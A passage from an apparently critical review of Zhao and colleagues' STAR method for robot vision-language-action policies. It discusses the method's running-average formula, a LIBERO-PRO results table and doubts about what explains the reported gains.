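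Their study also can't show whether either policy follows instructions correctly. They ran no episodes and always compared the predicted movement with the one recorded for the original instruction, so a policy that correctly turned right when the instruction changed from "left" to "right" would get a larger error.

### Changing hidden states without changing the attention weights

*STAR*, the method that Zhao and colleagues compared with token pruning, changes how the results of different layers combine, without altering attention. The researchers first painted over the requested object with the image's average colour and measured how much the action tokens' vectors changed, relative to their length. In π0.5, this change grew through the early and middle layers and shrank in the late ones. They concluded that information about the object fades before the network produces the movement.

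STAR tries to carry that information forward. If layer *k* would normally add the vector Δ*h* to a token, STAR replaces it in the last third of the layers with a running average:

$$m_k = \beta\, m_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta h_k$$

The coefficient β varies between 0.25 and 0.55. It is higher when the arm is moving steadily and lower when the arm turns or changes speed suddenly.

Zhao and colleagues point out that this operation does not modify the attention map. In a single pass through the network, the maps from the first two thirds of the layers are the same with and without STAR. The maps from later layers can still change, because the network computes their weights from the altered vectors.

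Across the policies and benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues tested, success rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points. The results for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, with 500 episodes per row for STAR, are less consistent:

| Change to the task | Without STAR | With STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Objects' appearance | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Objects' starting positions | 9.2% | 7.2% |
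| Requested object or goal | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Background and lighting | 65.8% | 65.0% |

Almost all of the gain comes from tasks with a different requested object or goal. Better grounding should help on these tasks, and the increase is too large to be due to chance alone. But better grounding should also have helped when the objects had moved, and success fell slightly on those tasks.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation that STAR works by carrying information about the object into the late layers. If it did, a constant β should help as well. With OpenVLA on a different benchmark, constant values gave average success rates between 30.3% and 31.6%, compared with 30.3% for the unmodified policy and 36.0% for the full method. Most of the benefit therefore depended on adjusting β to the arm's movement. This adjustment may make the robot's movements steadier without affecting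 which object it chooses. Recording where the gripper first closes, with and without STAR, would help to show whether STAR improves the choice of object or the steadiness of the movement.
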